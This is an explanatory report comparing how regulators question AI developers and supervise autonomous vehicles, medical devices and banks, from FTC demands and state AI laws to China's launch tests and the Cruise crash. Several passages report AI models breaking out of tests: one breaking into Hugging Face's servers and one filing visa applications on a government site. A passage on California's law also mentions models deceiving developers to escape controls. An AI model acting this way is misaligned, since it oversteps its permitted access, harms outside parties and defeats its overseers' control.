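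X did not pay. It argued that the notice had gone to Twitter, which no longer existed, and that X Corp had no duty to answer on its behalf. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X lost its appeal to the Full Federal Court in July 2025. The courts looked at the law of Nevada, where the companies had merged, and held that X Corp had taken over Twitter's duty to report. If X had won, a foreign company could have avoided a regulator's questions by merging with another company. Even so, the appeal was not decided until 21 months after the Commissioner issued the penalty.

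The Commissioner's notices about online hate produced better information. In January 2024 she published X's answers, which showed that the company had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 after Elon Musk bought it. The EU and British regulators might know as much about Grok's safety staff, but they have not told the public.

On 23 October 2025 the Commissioner sent notices to the makers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, which offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. She required the companies to explain how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The expectations apply to a wide range of internet services, so she could question these companies without first showing that their users share content with one another,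 an obstacle Ofcom faces with standalone chatbots. She also asked before Australia's binding industry codes on children's access to such content took effect in March 2026, so the companies had to describe their safeguards before the law required them to have any.

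## What can authorities in the United States, China and South Korea demand?

The United States has no federal law that makes AI developers answer a regulator's questions about dangerous models. Federal officials rely mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can question almost any business about its conduct. California makes the largest developers report on their own risks. China requires companies to submit documents and test results before they open a chatbot to the public. South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and enter offices under a law in force since January 2026, but it has promised to use these powers sparingly for at least the first year.

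### Two kinds of FTC demand

The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can make a company answer questions in writing through a 6(b) order or a civil investigative demand. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require reports and answers about a company's business, practices and management. The agency can use this power for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

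The FTC issues a civil investigative demand as part of an investigation. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to collect them. Someone at the company must swear that it has handed over everything the demand covers. The FTC can also require written answers under oath and call witnesses to testify, and a witness may refuse a question only by claiming a legal right or privilege.

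The same statute requires the FTC to follow the procedure for civil investigative demands when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, even if it relies on its section 6 powers, so it cannot use a study to avoid these rules. But a study can give the agency the suspicion it needs to open an investigation.

| | 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Usually a study | Investigation of a possible breach |
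| Suspicion | Not needed | The demand must state the suspected conduct |
| What the FTC can get | Written reports and answers, with supporting documents | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony, under oath |
| How a company objects | Petition to the Commission | Petition to the Commission within 20 days, or by the deadline for answering if that is sooner |
| If the company refuses | Daily penalty from 30 days after a notice of default; court order | Court order, then punishment for contempt |
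| Usual result | Published report | Lawsuit, settlement or a closed file |

A commissioner must sign either kind of demand, acting under a resolution of the full Commission, and cannot delegate the signing to staff. For a study, the commissioners vote on the orders. For investigations, one resolution can cover a whole subject for years. In November 2023 the FTC adopted a ten-year resolution for AI products and services, so staff who suspect an AI company of deceiving consumers can get a demand signed without another vote.

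The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court. The European Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring its first request. The daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order is small, because Congress set it at $100 in 1914 and adjustments for inflation have raised it only to several hundred dollars. In practice, an American company's main reasons to answer are that it expects to lose in court and that a public fight with the FTC would look bad.

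### The study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out what the three cloud companies had received for the billions they had invested in the two AI developers. Federal law requires White House clearance before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions, which probably helps explain why the FTC's AI studies have been small.

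The orders had five parts. The FTC asked for:

- the agreements, including side letters, and the reasons for each deal;
- documents showing how much influence each partner had over the other, down to the dates of regular meetings and who attended;
- analyses of the deal's effect on competition that anyone had prepared for senior managers;
- senior managers' documents since January 2022 on subjects such as exclusivity, pricing and privileged access;
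- everything the company had already given to any other government, including foreign ones, on the same matters.

The FTC could ask for the agreements by name because the press had reported the deals. The last request was an easy way to benefit from other regulators' work, since the FTC did not need to know what they had asked.

The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums invested were already public, including $13.75 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI and $8 billion from Amazon to Anthropic. The study added details of the contracts, which required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' own cloud services. It also found that at least one cloud company regularly received sensitive financial and business information.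 One cloud company's internal document warned that waiting for its own models to mature might leave it out of developing the necessary technology. Another internal document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

Readers cannot tell which companies wrote those documents. The FTC must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the report combines or anonymises much of the evidence and blacks out names and passages. It also reaches no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law.

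The commissioners disagreed about what the evidence meant. FTC chair Lina Khan said in the agency's announcement that the report showed how such partnerships could lock in developers and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, voted to publish the report because the company documents added valuable insights. But in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to a section on possible future harms to competition and advised readers to skip it or read it very sceptically. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He had a point, since the staff said a full analysis was beyond the report's scope. The report is better evidence of the contracts' terms than of their effects on the market.

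Ferguson became chair of the FTC three days after the report came out. The report proposed no penalty or change to the deals, and it mainly served to inform Congress, state officials and other regulators.

### The study of companion chatbots

Under Ferguson, the FTC used the same power again in September 2025. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) said it was studying chatbots that act as companions and what the companies had done to protect children and teenagers.

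The FTC asked how each company made money from users' engagement, how it designed and approved characters, and how it tested for harm before and after release. It also asked how the companies enforced their own age limits, what they told parents, and what they did with personal information from conversations. A company that earns more when a lonely teenager keeps talking has a reason to let the conversation continue. The question about money addresses this incentive, which an assessment of the chatbot's safeguards might not mention.

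By early December 2026, almost 15 months after issuing the orders, the FTC appears not to have published a report from the study. Its partnerships study took a year. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators as one reason. It was also facing lawsuits from parents, so it is hard to say how much the FTC's order contributed. The companies' answers remain confidential, and parents still cannot compare how the seven companies test their chatbots.

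### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about ChatGPT in 2023. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had opened a much wider investigation that summer into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The confirmation was unusual because FTC investigations are normally confidential.

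On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

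The FTC's request for marketing materials fits the law it enforces. The agency has no rule against letting an AI agent escape from a test, but it can act against a company that misleads consumers, so a gap between what the company advertised about safety and what its engineers recorded could support a case. It can also act against an unfair practice, but only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Such injury may be difficult to show when an agent breaks into another company's servers. However, the FTC Act has no exemption for research and testing like the one in the EU's AI Act, so the inquiry can continue even if the model was unreleased.

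On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands too (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The EU's AI Office cannot compel such interviews about a model. Testimony under oath lets an investigator ask why a company released a model after a bad test result and immediately follow up on an evasive answer.

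Anthropic received the demand for testimony on the day it began pitching its stock-market flotation to investors. It had warned them that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The timing and the focus on Anthropic give some support to the complaint of disproportionate scrutiny, though OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day. The complaint is hard to judge because the FTC's confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing whom else it questioned or why.

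*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit research group that tests developers' models. The FTC mostly has power to bring cases against organisations that operate for profit, but it can send a civil investigative demand to any legal entity that may hold relevant information. METR's records could show what a developer learnt from outside tests, and when, so the FTC would not have to rely on the developer's account. However, developers may give evaluators less access if they expect investigators to obtain the evaluators' notes.

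### Federal reporting and the bills in Congress

The federal government briefly had a reporting system for advanced models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order told companies developing models with more than 10^26 training operations to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and giving companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

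The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements until October 2026, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They cited no penalty or means of enforcement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

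The task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force has also given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies have signed a memorandum of understanding with the government and have good reasons not to offend it, but a court could not easily punish a company for breaking a rule that exists only in a statement.

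Ferguson also co-chairs the task force, and his agency sent its civil investigative demands five days after the task force demanded prompt disclosure. A company that reports an incident to the White House is therefore also telling the head of the FTC. Coglianese and colleagues expect firms to talk more freely in private contact, but that depends on firms not fearing what officials will do next.

Congress could give federal officials clearer powers, but has not. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill they introduced in 2025 would have let the Energy Department demand a developer's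 code, training data and weights.

By 4 December there were three leading proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the regulator would see:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
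- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer that wants approval has a strong reason to supply whatever the regulator needs to decide.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create evaluations without binding federal safety standards.

Evaluators inside a company could learn about a model that its staff use but the public will never see. A system that starts when a company applies for release would tend to reach such a model late or not at all. The SAFE AI draft therefore most directly addresses the problem that the summer's incidents exposed, though it has only one Republican backer.

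None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. In June a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). For now, the only American statutes that require developers to report on the dangers of advanced AI are state laws.

### California and New York

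California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement.

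Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their in-house use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Britain cannot require this, and it is unclear whether the EU can. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the law does not give the office a right to see the tests behind them.

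Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition, stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had to report it to California only if the deception clause applied. The same event was reported under the EU's broader duty.

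New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, follows California's model but is stricter about incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot use it yet.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
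| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Under both laws, the state receives the information listed in the statute rather than requesting it. A company can black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but in California it must keep the complete version for five years. An attorney general who suspects a breach can ask for that version using the office's ordinary investigative powers.

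Outsiders can also use the public framework to check whether a company keeps its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can word them loosely, which makes a breach harder to prove. The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, so the public knows little about what companies have reported.

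State attorneys general have been more active under consumer-protection laws, many of which include a power similar to the FTC's. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI because he suspected them of presenting their chatbots as mental-health tools. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over Grok's sexualised images. Curi reported that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the same day as the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. A lawsuit gives the states another way to get documents, because each side in an American civil case can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. OpenAI might have to give the states much of what it gives the FTC.

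### China: documents and tests before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Before opening a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must pass a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The local office checks the application and passes it to the national CAC.

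The company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. Officials also put questions to the model themselves. An official technical document of 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets out how companies should test the training data and the model's answers:

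| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
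| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Fixed tests also require every applicant to produce the same kind of results, so officials do not have to guess which internal results a company holds. The American and European documentation rules give developers much more freedom to choose their tests.

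The tests are weak in what they cover. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The CAC therefore learns a lot from an application about what a chatbot will say about politics, and much less about whether an agent could break out of a test environment. The company also writes its own question bank and marks most of the answers, although officials can check them with their own questions.

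Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets regulators inspect a service after launch. The company must explain, on request, the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and provide technical and data support. Officials must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential. On paper, the duty to provide data support goes further than the EU's standing documentation duty. But the CAC does not publish its Article 19 questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how often it uses the power or what it learns.

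The CAC publishes the names of approved services. It had registered 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. An app that calls an approved model needs only a simpler local registration. The CAC said that a campaign it began in April 2025 had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including some that had skipped registration. A company that refuses to cooperate can lose permission to operate in China, which is a stronger threat than any fine the FTC can impose for failing to respond. The CAC can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

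The Interim Measures do not apply to research, or to AI that a company uses only in-house. The Chinese system is therefore strict when a model launches but, like the European one, has a gap before then. A laboratory can train and use a powerful model for months without filing anything under these rules, and the CAC would see it only when the company wanted to offer it to the public.

### South Korea: a power on hold

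South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a company if it discovers or suspects a breach of the main duties, or receives a complaint. The ministry can require the company to submit documents, and it can send officials to the company's offices to inspect records and facilities. It can then order the company to stop or correct any breach. A complaint is enough to start an investigation, whereas an American investigator needs a stated suspicion.

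Officials can check, among other things, whether companies tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models that reach 10^26 training operations and meet other conditions must assess risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the ministry. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all the conditions.

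Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they reach 1 trillion won in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. This gives the ministry someone in the country to ask for information, which the Italian authority did not have when DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it.

The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that takes in a trillion won a year. As enacted, the law applies the fine to three failures: not telling users about generative AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. Refusing to hand over a document is not one of them, so the ministry would first have to issue a corrective order and could fine the company only if it disobeyed.

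The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. During that time it planned to use its fact-finding power only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. This gave the start-ups that had complained about unclear rules time to prepare, but the ministry gave up an early chance to learn how companies were applying the rules. It could have suspended only the fines and kept asking for documents, because a regulator with little experience of AI has the most to gain from asking questions in the first year.

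## What do transport, medical and financial regulators learn about AI in their sectors?

Regulators in these sectors learn about AI mostly through routine oversight. Firms must report certain facts without being asked, and many need a permit or licence to operate. America's road-safety agency expects about 9,600 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives a description of most AI medical devices before they go on sale, and bank examiners can inspect a bank's files on its models. But the best-documented case, a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023, shows that a company can file every report on time and still omit the most serious fact.

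### What continuous supervision adds

A regulator that has supervised a firm for years can compare the firm's new answers with its earlier filings and past incidents. It may also be able to stop the firm from operating, which is a greater threat than most of the fines in AI law.

| Regulator | What firms must file routinely | What it can demand or inspect | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
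| US road-safety agency | Crash reports | Sworn answers, documents, data | The right to leave a defect unrepaired |
| California's motor vehicle department | Permit applications, some crash reports | Video and data from a crash | The permit to run driverless cars |
| FDA | Applications before sale, injury reports | Factories, design and complaint records | Permission to sell the device |
| US bank examiners | Regular financial reports | Any record, and staff under oath | The bank's freedom to expand and, in the extreme, its charter |
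| UK financial regulators | Regular returns, notice of serious problems | Documents, interviews, an expert report at the firm's expense | Authorisation to trade |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has the weakest control over who enters the market. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. It relies instead on recalls and on a broad power to make anyone file reports or answer specific questions. It can send a special order to one company or a general order to many.

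### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA sent a general order to the companies that make or run vehicles with automated driving. It covers two kinds of technology. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

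| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report for this alone | 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report | 15th of the next month |
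| Important new facts about a crash in the five-day group | 15th of the next month | 15th of the next month |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before it began, so a company cannot avoid reporting because the software switched off just before impact. The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

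Until June 2025, NHTSA's order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update after ten days. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which justify renewing the order in 2026, that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own officials often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. The order now names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from them, including updates.

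NHTSA also ended two requirements that had given it a way to check companies' accounts. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, so a company that stays silent has made no statement that officials could later prove false. And when several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, only one now has to report a crash. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little and caused confusion, and its data page still warns that multiple reports can inflate totals. But NHTSA could also have used duplicates to check a carmaker's account of a crash against an operator's.

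The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions its software was designed for. Readers of the public data can count crashes in which driver assistance was on, but often cannot tell what the software did. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but redacted details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with three other deaths.

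### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials after the crash, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former staff and contractors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with regulators on 3 October. Notes from one preparatory meeting called it "the biggest issue". Cruise decided to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

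| Agency | Its control over Cruise | Cruise's first account | How it learnt of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Recalls, crash reports | Video call; the video stopped at the impact | Asked for the file and watched it |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits for driverless cars | Meeting; the two sides dispute how much of the video played | From another government agency, by its own account |
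| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Permits to carry passengers | Phone call that did not mention the dragging | Written request of 5 October, answered on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | No permits | Video meeting; the whole video played | Saw it and asked |

City officials, who do not license driverless cars, got the clearest account. They had Cruise replay the video up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

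NHTSA emailed Cruise for the video file as its call was ending, and the company sent it less than three hours later. About an hour after that, Cruise filed its compulsory one-day report, which omitted the dragging, although the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging, and none of the reviewers raised it. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there was nothing to update. It first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, at GM's urging. NHTSA's request for the original recording had obtained this information within hours, about a month before reporting under the standing order did.

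The DMV's experience with Cruise shows how much the wording of a request matters. On 10 October it asked for the video from all nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the impact. Three days later Cruise showed officials a longer recording from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Officials objected and insisted on the nine-camera video, which Cruise uploaded the same day. They could spot the substitution because they had already seen at least part of the nine-camera video.

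The CPUC gave Cruise 14 days to answer its request, and Cruise took the full 14 days. Its written answer described the car pulling over but did not mention that a woman was underneath, although the accompanying video showed this. Cruise maintained that it had offered to show the video in a call on the first day. The analyst who took the call denied this under oath, and the official who sent the request swore in a declaration filed with the CPUC that Cruise had never offered them the video.

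On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, partly because it considered the cars unsafe and partly because Cruise had withheld the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles. The other penalties came later and were small:

- The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised. Cruise offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500 and told it to submit the Quinn Emanuel report. In June 2024 the commission imposed the higher sum, $7,500 for each of 15 days of withholding, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum. It rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).
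- In September 2024 NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required reports every 90 days for two years on Cruise's mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accept three years of conditions in exchange for a deferred prosecution.

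These payments total about $2.1 million, far less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian. Losing its permits cost Cruise much more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, before Cruise had resumed paid driverless rides.

It is harder to establish whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but some employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel worked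 for both Cruise and GM, and Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, noticed that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

### Requests to Tesla and Waymo

When NHTSA suspects a safety defect, it normally opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis before closing the case or seeking a recall. In October 2024 it began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility. By July 2026 the case had become an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

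On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, Tesla's earlier answers had included an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had removed radar from some of its cars in 2021 and relied on cameras instead. NHTSA now wanted all related messages, test records and data, which might show engineers knew the cameras had a weakness. It also asked about 15 marketing claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

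NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas, after reports of cars running red lights and turning into the wrong lane. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report published on 新浪汽车, lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in December, with answers due on 19 January 2026. Tesla obtained five more weeks after explaining that it had 8,313 records to check by hand and could manage about 300 a day. That is a plausible reason for delay, but the cars stayed on the road during the extension.

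In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis would handle bad weather and other hazards. The answers were due on 19 June, three days before the service opened in Austin, and Tesla asked the agency to keep them confidential. Within days of the launch, NHTSA was looking into robotaxis breaking traffic laws, as Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reported. In August, the agency opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports, some of which had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

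On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service, NHTSA began examining how the company had certified a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on a determination that some safety standards did not apply. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that Tesla had to answer under oath. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA was asking for this evidence after passengers were already riding.

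Waymo has issued more recalls. NHTSA began investigating the company in May 2024 over collisions and traffic violations, and closed the case in July 2025 after Waymo had recalled its software twice. That October the agency opened another case, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then counted 19 similar incidents, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions, due on 20 January 2026, and within days Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. Because the recall came before the answers were due, the investigation and the school district's count probably did more to prompt it than Waymo's answers did.

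### Medical devices

The FDA gets more information before a product reaches the public. For most AI devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, the maker must file an application describing what the device does and how well it performed in tests. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers also describe the model, its training and test data, its results for different groups of patients, and their plans for monitoring it in use.

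Makers may update an AI model often, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a maker to file a "predetermined change control plan" instead. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, but it must keep records of the tests. The FDA therefore approves the test method in advance but may see the results only if it inspects the maker.

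FDA inspectors can enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and read its design, testing and complaint records. The agency can also demand records before a visit or instead of one. Since 2 February 2026, new quality rules have also let inspectors read firms' internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules generally kept from them. These may be the most useful documents for an outsider, because a firm's own staff use them to list what is going wrong.

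In 2022 the FDA inspected iRhythm, whose Zio AT heart monitor relies on software to detect irregular rhythms. In a warning letter in May 2023, the agency objected that the company had marketed the monitor for high-risk patients without clearance for that use, and had changed the device without applying again. The monitor also stopped sending heart recordings for review once it reached a transmission limit.

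Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. This works less well for AI that gives advice. If software misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out there was anything to report. A device maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model may also lack the details about it that the FDA wants. The model's developer can send them to the FDA in a confidential "master file", without showing them to the device maker, but does not have to.

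### Banks and expert reports

American bank examiners have the widest access. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance telling banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff test them, and document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand it. An examiner can therefore choose a model to review from the list. The AI Act gives the AI Office no comparable list of the systems a developer uses in-house.

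Access to lending data let New York's financial regulator check for discrimination without relying on the lender's description of its algorithm. In November 2019 customers complained that Apple's credit card, which Goldman Sachs issued, gave women lower limits than their husbands. The regulator obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants and analysed the lending decisions. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

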